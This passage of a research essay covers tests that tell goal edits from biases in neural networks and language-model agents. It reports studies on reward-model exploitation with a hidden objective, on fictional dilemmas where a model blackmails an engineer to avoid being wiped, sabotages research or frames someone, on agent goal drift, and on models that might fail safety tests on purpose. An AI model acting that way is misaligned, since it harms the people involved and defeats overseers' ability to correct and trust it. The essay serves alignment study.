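where $\pi$ is the policy before the edit and $\pi'$ the policy after it. In the softmax formula, an action bias gives the same $\Delta$ in every situation, while a goal edit gives a $\Delta$ that depends on where the two actions lead.

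Suppose the way to the corner goes right at one junction and left at another. A bias to the right might shift the odds of turning right by +2 at both junctions, while a new goal of reaching the corner might shift them by +2 at the first and −2 at the second. The bias therefore looks perfectly reliable and the goal looks erratic if we measure the shift toward turning right. If we instead measure the shift toward the turn that leads to the corner, the goal scores +2 at both junctions and the bias scores +2 and then −2.

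A vector that makes a model use the same phrases with the same force on every prompt has a reliable effect, but that doesn't show that it changed a goal. A test of reliability should define in advance what counts as progress toward the outcome in each situation, and include situations where progress requires opposite actions. Even then, a vector may change something more local than a goal. For instance, the cheese vector seems to have made the model act as if cheese were absent from only one location.

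### Training toward a hidden objective

A change made by training persists without further intervention, so the harder question for trained edits is how widely they apply across situations. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model to test this. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models have flaws, such as overrating certain kinds of answer. Marks and colleagues first taught a language model about a set of these flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit other flaws, including some it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

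If training had only built a list of reflexes, the model would have needed to practise each one separately. Suppose it learned to put a proverb in every letter and a rhyme in every recipe because the reward model scored both highly. Neither reflex would make it mention the weather in answers about chess, even if the reward model scored that highly too. For the new behaviour to appear without practice, something has to connect it to the practised ones, and the connection is that the reward model would score them all highly.

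That is good evidence against separate reflexes, but it doesn't establish that the model was trying to get high scores. It had learned about the held-out flaws beforehand, so it may have picked up a broader rule of doing whatever it had read that reward models like. It may also have adopted a character. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compare the result to their hope that training a model on some of a character's traits will bring out the rest. A model playing a character could exploit the held-out flaws without wanting high scores, just as an actor who has read that Scrooge hoards coal can act that out without wanting to save money.

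The swap from the button experiment would help here. A tester could tell the model that the reward model has changed and now penalises one of the behaviours it used to reward. A model pursuing high scores should drop that behaviour and keep the others. A model playing a character defined by the original list has no reason to drop it. A model playing a character who wants high scores would drop it too, but it isn't clear that the difference between playing that character and having the goal matters.

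### Training on actions and training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in three fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an email agent learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and finds evidence of the engineer's affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the others, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of runs across the three dilemmas.

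The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of a model declining similar temptations. They then generated better examples by temporarily adding instructions about ethics, which made the model in each example more likely to explain its reasons. Finally, they replaced the dilemmas with conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and the model only gives advice.

| Training examples | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour on the three dilemmas (%) |
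|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Declining similar temptations | 30 | 15 |
| Declining with better reasons | about 29 | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advising users on ethical problems | 3 | about 1 |

The models in the bottom two rows both behaved well on the test, so it no longer showed a difference between them. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained to give advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

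The advice model's success depended on seeing good reasoning about the problems in its training conversations, and can't be explained by the subject of those conversations. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the training barely helped, and misbehaviour stood at 19 per cent.

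The results fit the explanation that training on reasons changed what the model pursues and training on actions gave it a habit, but they also fit a broad bias toward caution. In all three dilemmas the right choice is to hold back, so a model that had merely become reluctant to do anything drastic would score well. To rule this out, the tests would need cases where the right choice is to take initiative, such as warning a user about a dangerous mistake that nobody asked the model to look for.

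In another of the team's results, the model's behavior looks more like a response to a cue. When the team changed only the AI's name in one version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under other names than as Claude. If its good conduct depended entirely on its goals, the name should make no difference.

#### Documents, stories and later training

The team also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. With a large, well-made set, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though few if any of the stories concerned blackmail. Part of this drop may come from a belief edit. After such training, a model answered differently when the researchers asked what it thinks than when they asked what Claude thinks, which suggests that it had learned facts about a character it didn't fully identify with.

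To test whether the change lasted, the researchers trained a smaller model on the documents and then applied reinforcement learning. The benefit survived, and the model ended up better than one that hadn't been trained on the documents. This was a fairly easy test, because the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less durable effect. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. It also didn't extend to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, where models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same.

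Whether a trained goal lasts depends on the training that follows. Anyone who claims that it lasts should say what training it lasted through, preferably including some that rewards the system for something unrelated.

Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned them identically, and found that the models could end up with different values. A set of training examples, such as mazes with the cheese always in the corner, doesn't determine what the system should pursue elsewhere, so what it learned earlier helps determine that.

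Researchers disagree somewhat about how often alignment training generalizes beyond its own examples. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in audits over several turns of conversation. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

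These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues tested whether a remedy for a failure that researchers can already measure also worked on further examples of the same failure. A character is supposed to govern behaviour in situations nobody has listed, which requires much more breadth.

### Measuring the depth of an implanted belief

Nobody has yet published a standard set of tests for how deep an edit to a goal goes, but research on beliefs offers a good model. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of implanting 24 false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20. The second edited the weights directly, one short statement at a time. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the claim, mixed with as many ordinary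 web pages.

The first tests measured generality, or whether a model used the false claim in tasks that don't mention the temperature for cakes. The tasks included writing software for a smart oven, describing safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted model and the one trained on documents both used the claim in tasks like these, except when the claim was wildly implausible. The direct edit usually changed one consequence of the claim and left others unchanged.

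Next, the researchers challenged the belief by telling the model that someone had just trained it on something false and asking it to answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the belief for four turns. The prompted model often gave in, while the model trained on documents mostly kept the belief and sometimes tried to persuade the second model of it. Asking a similarly trained reasoning model to think for longer made no consistent difference.

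Slocum and colleagues also probed the model's internal representations. Ordinary truth probes classified the claims from both prompts and documents as true. A probe trained to separate implanted falsehoods from real knowledge detected most of the falsehoods, but it missed the most plausible claims that the model had learned from documents. They point out that a claim can look different inside a model for reasons other than disbelief, since invented documents have their own style.

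The prompt, which is a held edit, did well on generality but badly under pressure, so an edit that works across many situations may still fail when challenged. An edit's effect can also vary by task. A model implanted with the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

All three kinds of test have a counterpart for goals. A tester can give the system tasks where its supposed goal matters only indirectly, tell it that the goal is artificial, and look for the target in its activations. Resistance to argument means something different for a goal than for a belief, because a belief should change in response to good evidence, while a person who learns why she loves the sea needn't stop loving it. Reflexes such as the knee jerk also resist argument. Testing generality with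 the indirect tasks is the most useful of the three for telling a goal from a reflex, because those tasks call for actions that no single reflex would produce.

### Goal drift in long runs

Agents that work for hours can lose their goals even if no one edits those goals. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set the agent's goal as either minimising carbon emissions or maximising profit. Clients and colleagues sent messages that pressed the agent toward the opposite aim but never ordered it to change.

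Another version directly tested whether the agent would return to its real goal of cutting emissions. The agent first had to pursue profit for a while as a means to that goal, then notice when it had made enough and switch back. The researchers compared its purchases after the profit phase with those in an undisturbed run. If it put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks in the undisturbed run and 60 per cent after the profit phase, its drift score was 0.2. The researchers separately scored its failure to sell the stocks it had bought for profit.

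Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs of this kind, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought correctly but increasingly failed to sell what it already held.

Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drifted because their instructions had become too distant. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with one repeated token, keeping the total length the same, and most of the drift went away. When they replaced the agent's earlier actions with random strings, drift rose again. They suggest that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, which would make drift a kind of habit formed within a single run. The evidence is only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. An agent that copied gibberish would also get the maximum drift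 score, so a high score could reflect a breakdown rather than a lost goal.

#### Taking over from another agent

Newer models drift less in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure in seven models or variants released in 2025. They then had GPT-4o mini play the first 30 steps, during which it drifted, and had the newer models continue from its record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal.

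The models that took over had no altered activations and no history of their own, only the text, and the correct goal was still in the system prompt. So text alone can lead one model to take up a goal that another was pursuing. Running a fresh, unedited copy on the same text after a one-time edit would test for this possibility.

In a further experiment, each model maximised profit for 15 steps, and then Menon and colleagues replaced that goal in the system prompt with low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could reason before acting. Without that reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, and so did Qwen3-235B.

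Here the models' pursuit of profit outlasted the instruction that started it. That durability is impressive, but the models may only have been continuing what they were already doing. The stocks on offer varied each quarter, so the models weren't just repeating company names, but they could still have been repeating a procedure, such as buying whatever showed the highest return. They may also have taken the record of 15 profitable quarters as evidence of what their employer wanted. Giving them a new way to make a profit that requires a quite different action would help to distinguish a surviving goal from a surviving procedure.

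Some apparent drift is only misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini struggled to return to its goal after a takeover until the researchers stated explicitly that the budget included stocks already held, and then it returned consistently. Obeying the system prompt in a single clear test at the start of a run also predicts little about whether a model will drift later. When a user's message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the quickest to inherit drift.

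### Separating the target from its cues

Suppose a developer has trained an agent to buy shares in low-emission companies on a trading screen, and wants to know whether it now pursues lower emissions. The developer needs to test the agent in situations that look very different from the training but still let it lower emissions, and in situations that look like the training but where its choices don't affect emissions.

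For the first set, the agent might use a booking tool to choose a journey, schedule a computing job for hours when wind power is plentiful, or answer a question in Spanish about boilers. Some of these situations should require the opposite of the trained action. For example, the cleaner company had the lower number on the trading screen, but if cars are rated in kilometres per litre, the cleaner car has the higher number.

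For the second set, the developer can keep the trading screen and its emissions column but tell the agent that the figures are placeholders with no connection to any company. The table shows what three explanations predict, assuming the unedited agent picks each option half the time.

| Situation | Choice counted | New goal | Reflex to the emissions column | Bias toward low numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
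| Trading screen with real figures | Lower number | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trading screen with placeholder figures | Lower number | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cars rated in kilometres per litre | Higher number | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Identical cars with catalogue numbers | Lower number | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An agent that has come to believe, mistakenly, that its users want low emissions would also match the column for a new goal. To distinguish the two, the user can say that emissions don't matter to them and that the agent may choose freely between otherwise equal options. The mistaken agent should then lose its preference for low emissions, while an agent with a new goal should keep it.

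Each row needs many different situations, perhaps 40, none of which the developer used to tune the edit. Running one situation 40 times gives a precise result for that situation but almost no information about how broadly the change holds. The developer should record both the average change and the number of situations in which behaviour moves the wrong way. As with a detour test, the developer should also run an unedited copy through the same situations after telling it in plain words to minimise emissions.

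The developer can then repeat the set at different times. Some runs should come after a long stretch of unrelated work, and some should continue from the record of an agent that bought high-emission shares. In others, the booking tool should return an error, so that the agent has to find another way to book the train or give up. The developer should run a final round after training the model further on something unrelated, such as summarising legal documents. If the edit is a steering vector, the final round should instead come after the developer has stopped adding it.

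## Reaching a verdict when the tests disagree

An edited system will rarely pass every test or fail every one. It may get around most obstacles but not respond to a change in the value of its target, or it may pursue the target for hours in one setting and never in another. Someone then has to judge what kind of edit the mixed results indicate, and collecting more behavioural data may not help.

### Two explanations for one change

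Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone never determines what an agent wants. They split an agent into a reward $R$, which gives the worth of each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward into a policy, so that $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward is.

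The mouse that now goes to the corner therefore fits both of these descriptions:

- It wants the corner, and its planner gets it what it wants: $\pi_{\text{after}} = p(R_{\text{corner}})$.
- It wants cheese, and its new planner takes it to the corner whatever it wants: $\pi_{\text{after}} = p'(R_{\text{cheese}})$.

Testing the mouse in more mazes can't separate the two descriptions, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

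Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to produce the policy, and some absurd ones contain almost nothing else. In one, the agent wants nothing and its behaviour is built in. In another, the agent gets a reward for whatever it does. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also makes the program barely longer, and it turns a mouse that wants the corner into one that hates the corner and always does the worst thing for itself.

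This kind of ambiguity matters because explanations of an edited network can agree about its present behaviour but disagree about what the next edit will do. If the mouse has its old planner and a new reward, a similar edit aimed at another square should send it there. If its planner now goes to the corner regardless, there is no reason to expect that. The ambiguity would be harmless in physics, where, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, we can use either of two theories that make exactly the same predictions.

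To choose between explanations, we need assumptions that don't come from the behaviour. The most useful assumption is that the edit left the planner unchanged, so any change in the policy must come from what the mouse wants or believes. This is more plausible if the edited mouse still finds real cheese as well as it did before. It is also a safer assumption for a small activation edit than for further training, which can change skills and goals together.

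Besides a fixed planner, we have to assume that the rewards are for outcomes and not for the moves themselves. Otherwise, we could explain a lean to the right as a desire to make rightward moves. We also have to assume that the mouse wants the same thing in every maze, because a mouse stuck against a wall might want to be on the square beside the wall. Under these three assumptions, a mouse that keeps getting stuck on the way to the corner, in mazes it could solve for cheese, isn't pursuing the corner.

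Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything relevant, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, but they doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions. Looking inside the network provides evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks, but someone still has to decide which part of the network counts as the reward.

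### Four standards for a goal

People who agree about every result may still disagree about the verdict, because they expect different things of a goal.

The biologist Daniel McShea counts a system as goal-directed, to a greater or lesser degree, if it behaves flexibly and persistently. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) reject a sharp line between human intentions and the rest of goal-directed nature. Their example is someone who means to clear the pine cones from the front yard, stops for a snack, breaks off for a more urgent chore and would rather be doing something else, but eventually gets out there. This standard is attractive because we can apply the same measurements to a bacterium, a person and a network without first agreeing on which of them have minds. It also allows for mixed results, since Lee and McShea set no cut-off and expect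 a system to be more goal-directed in some circumstances than in others. However, a mouse that wrongly expects cheese in the corner can score as highly as one that wants the corner, so the measurements don't show what an edit changed.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson's standard requires that a representation of the outcome guide the action. This explains how rats can pass a devaluation test, and it allows for goals whose targets don't exist. Lee and McShea recount Scheffler's 1959 objection to theories in which signals from the target guide the search. He pointed out that people have looked for the Holy Grail, though no signal from it can have guided them. An edited mouse heading for a bare square is similar, since nothing there attracts it. But the evidence for a guiding representation can itself be mixed, as it was for the rats that passed only one of the two habit tests.

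The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. This avoids disputes about what counts as a representation, and new data can always overturn the verdict. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi_U(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

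Here $U$ is the supposed goal, written as a score for each outcome. $D$ is a decision, $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ is what the system can observe when making it, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. Each $\pi_U$ is a model of a system that pursues $U$ at a given skill level and is otherwise as random as possible. In simple cases these models are softmax policies with different values of $T$. The formula measures how much better the best of these models predicts the real system than random guessing does.

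MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that has cheese to its left or right and goes toward it with probability 0.8. The best model also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the mouse's choices is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

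The score depends heavily on which mazes we use. Suppose one edited mouse wants the corner and takes the branch that leads there with probability 0.9, while another turns right with probability 0.9 regardless of where the corner is. If the corner is to the right at every junction, both mice score 0.37 per junction for pursuing the corner. If it is to the right at three quarters of the junctions, the right-turning mouse's score falls to 0.08, and at half of them it falls to zero. The corner-seeking mouse scores 0.37 in all three cases.

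An experimenter should also choose a target that the system is unlikely to reach by accident, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the system was trying to. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal in a grid world with a cliff from one square to as many as four. The score for pursuing the goal fell, even though the policy was always optimal.

Some ambiguities remain however carefully we choose the mazes. A mouse that reliably avoids cheese scores as highly for pursuing cheese as one that reliably seeks it, though MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to the avoider's score. They also prove that if a system's actions affect an end only through certain means, it scores at least as highly for pursuing the means as for pursuing the end, so the score can't always distinguish a goal edit from a plan edit. And any system that acts predictably gets the maximum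 score for pursuing its own actions, so a mouse that always moves right gets the maximum score for pursuing rightward moves.

### Retargeting the search

Under the strictest of the four standards, which comes from AI research, a system has a goal if it contains a general search process and a separate target that the process reads, much as a satnav has a route-finder and a box for the address. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed using such a structure to control AI systems. Researchers would find the search process and the system's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, then set the search to aim at that concept. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search.

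If a network does work this way, there is little room for dispute. A goal edit changes the target, and we should be able to set a second and a third target with equal success. The network would use all its old skills to pursue the new target, so it should pass detour tests about as well as it did before the edit.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that trained systems work by retargetable search. He argued that this is a very specific claim about how intelligence works and that there is little evidence for it. Search also takes a lot of computation, and a model that can do $10^{15}$ calculations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the intelligence would lie in coming up with those plans, and changing the target might not change which plans it came up with.

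Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean trying everything. A good search uses estimates of which options are promising, and it can produce those estimates for any target by solving an easier version of the problem. If we ignore the walls of a maze, for instance, the distance to any square is just the straight-line distance. This estimate works for every destination, so it moves when the target does. (It also means that some sensitivity to straight-line distance, which the maze network may have had, is not in itself a sign that a system has no goal.)

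Shah then asked why training would produce general estimates in a system that only ever has one goal, since shortcuts specific to that goal would be faster. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose search could in principle aim at something other than winning, such as a goal about its number of pawns. But its methods for judging positions are all about winning, and its stored endgames would be useless for the new goal. The commenter thought that finding equally good shortcuts for that goal would probably require a new round of learning.

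Wentworth answered that a capable system has many goals because it breaks a large problem into smaller ones and searches for a solution to each. Researchers would retarget only the "outermost call", the search that starts all the others. As evidence that this is possible, he pointed to people, including a colleague whose job had involved finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party and getting books to other countries by Christmas. Shah accepted that a trained system could be built like this and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail, but he expected real systems to depend more on habits tuned to their training, with search playing a minor part.

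A third reader accepted the point about shortcuts but thought a retargeted system would still pursue its new goal well enough to be useful. The commenter who brought up Stockfish expected a much larger loss of ability, comparable to going back to an older generation of machine learning.

Wentworth's argument from people's jobs applies fairly well to language-model agents, because their tasks vary widely from one prompt to the next. It applies much less well to the maze network, which only learned to reach cheese. In either case, a separate target is good evidence of a goal but shouldn't be a requirement. A system that reaches the same outcome by whatever route is available has a goal in the sense used here, even if nobody can find a separate target inside it.

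### New goals with old shortcuts

If a network uses both search and shortcuts, an edit may change the target of the search but leave the shortcuts unchanged. The system would then have a new goal but still fail many tests.

Suppose that at each junction the new target adds 3 to the exponent for the branch toward it, and an old shortcut adds 2 for the branch toward the old target. Where these are the same branch, the mouse takes it with probability 0.99. Where they differ, the mouse takes the branch toward the new target with probability 0.73. If the shortcut adds 4 instead of 2, that probability falls to 0.27, so the mouse usually takes the branch toward the old target even though it has a new goal.

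Recording which target the failures favor, as well as how many there are, therefore helps distinguish old shortcuts from general damage. Old shortcuts produce errors that favor the old target, and the system stays reliable wherever the old and new targets call for the same action, whereas general damage would scatter the errors.

An experimenter could explain every wrong turn by another leftover shortcut, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a suitable choice of planner can always account for behavior that doesn't fit the proposed goal. We should therefore accept a shortcut as an explanation only if the unedited system would plausibly have learned it and it predicts failures in layouts that nobody has tried yet.

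### Three objections

One objection is that goals and biases aren't distinct, because enough biases together make a goal. Lee and McShea do define persistence as a bias toward the goal, and a mouse with the right bias for every situation would behave exactly like a mouse that wanted to reach the corner.

This is correct, and under the definition used here such a mouse has the goal. But it would need a great many biases. A maze with 20 gates that can each be open or shut has about a million layouts. Many of them call for the same moves, so the mouse wouldn't need a million separate biases, but a list learned from a thousand layouts should still have gaps. A mouse that succeeds in 40 layouts picked at random, most of which it has never seen, probably isn't using a list. Something is adjusting its moves to the walls so that they lead to the corner, and this adjustment distinguishes a goal from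 a collection of biases. A single steering vector that pushes the mouse to the right doesn't adjust its moves to the walls.

Another objection is that a system may fail a test because it lacks the ability to pass, even if it has the goal. Arghal and colleagues raise this about language models, citing work by Everitt and colleagues that measures goal-directedness relative to a model's capabilities. They add that a model with hidden goals might fail a safety test on purpose. A failure is therefore weak evidence that a goal is absent until we know that the system could have passed.

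The runs with real cheese, described earlier as a comparison for detour tests, can show whether a failure is due to weak ability. Deliberate failure is harder to rule out, and behaviour alone may not be enough.

People also fail these tests, but nobody concludes that they have no goals. They miss shortcuts on familiar routes, keep routines that no longer serve a purpose, and, as Wentworth says, mostly operate "out of cache".

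We are generous to people partly because we have other evidence, such as what they tell us and what they do when the stakes are higher, and partly because we make assumptions about them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that behaviour alone can't explain why people often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions about what people are like. We aren't justified in extending those assumptions to a network whose activations someone has just overwritten. The better lesson from human failures is that a verdict should cover a particular behaviour in a particular range of situations. A woman who drives to her old office on a Saturday morning is acting from habit, but she may still have chosen her career with great care.

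### What a verdict should contain

"The edit changed the goal" is too short to be useful, because it leaves out where the claim holds and what else could be true. A better verdict has four parts:

- the target, described precisely enough that someone else could move it and predict what the system will do
- the range of situations tested, including whether the edit was still in place
- the tests the system passed and failed, each with the result for the unedited system
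- the rival explanations that the results haven't excluded

Two people with different standards can then agree on the verdict even if only one of them would use the word "goal".

In an invented case, a network drives a cart round a simulated warehouse. It has learned to fetch blue crates, which were usually in the northern aisles during training, and to take any crate loaded onto the cart to the hatch of the same colour. A researcher tries to make the cart fetch red crates instead by adding a steering vector at every step.

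For the detour tests, the researcher removes the blue crates and blocks the direct path to a red one, so the only route to it starts by leading away from it. The unedited cart takes the same tests with a blue crate in place of the red one. For the value test, the researcher trains two copies of the edited cart in a separate room, one to avoid red crates and the other to avoid green ones, then returns both to the warehouse.

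| Test | With the vector | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches red first when both colours are in random places | 38 of 40 | 3 of 40 without the vector |
| Fetches red again after delivering a red crate | 35 of 40 | 4 of 40 without the vector |
| Takes the red crate to the red hatch | 37 of 40 | 38 of 40 without the vector |
| Completes a detour that starts by going north | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 for the unedited cart and a blue crate |
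| Completes a detour that starts by going south | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 for the unedited cart and a blue crate |
| Fetches red after learning to avoid red | 31 of 40 | 36 of 40 after learning to avoid green |

The cart follows the red crates wherever they are, so it doesn't just have a bias toward one direction or area. It goes back for more of them, so it wasn't fetching a single red crate on the way to a blue one. It didn't take them to the blue hatch, as it should have if the vector had made red crates look blue to it. The edited cart completes 26 of the 40 detours, while a simulated cart that always shortens its straight-line distance to the nearest red crate completes none.

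Two awkward results remain. The cart does badly when it has to start by going south, and in ten of those eleven failures it ends up in the northern aisles, although they are empty. It also barely responds to the change in value, since the difference between 31 and 36 could easily be due to chance. But if the unedited cart responds just as weakly in the same test with blue crates, this network may not adjust to changes in value, whatever it is pursuing, and the second result is weak evidence about the edit.

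The researcher could write:

- Target: red crates, wherever they are in the warehouse.
- Range: this warehouse, with the vector in place. The cart goes back to blue crates as soon as the vector is removed.
- Tests: it passed those for position, repetition, delivery and northward detours, and was unreliable on southward detours. The value test was uninformative.
- Rivals still standing: the cart may have kept its old goal of fetching blue crates alongside the new one, or it may approach red crates by flexible routes without regard to what they are worth.

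McShea could call the cart highly goal-directed, but less so when its route starts southward. Someone using Dickinson's standard would not call this a goal until the cart responded to a change in value. By Dennett's standard, red crates are the best short description of what the cart pursues, and adding a pull to the north improves the predictions. Wentworth's standard would require looking inside the network, or at least a second vector, made the same way, that sends the cart after green crates.

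One more experiment would help explain the southward failures. The researcher puts a blue crate in a southern aisle, leaves the northern aisles empty, and repeats the southward detours to a red crate. If the cart's goal is still to reach blue crates, its errors should now take it to the blue crate. If it has only kept an old habit of going where blue crates used to be, its errors should still take it north.
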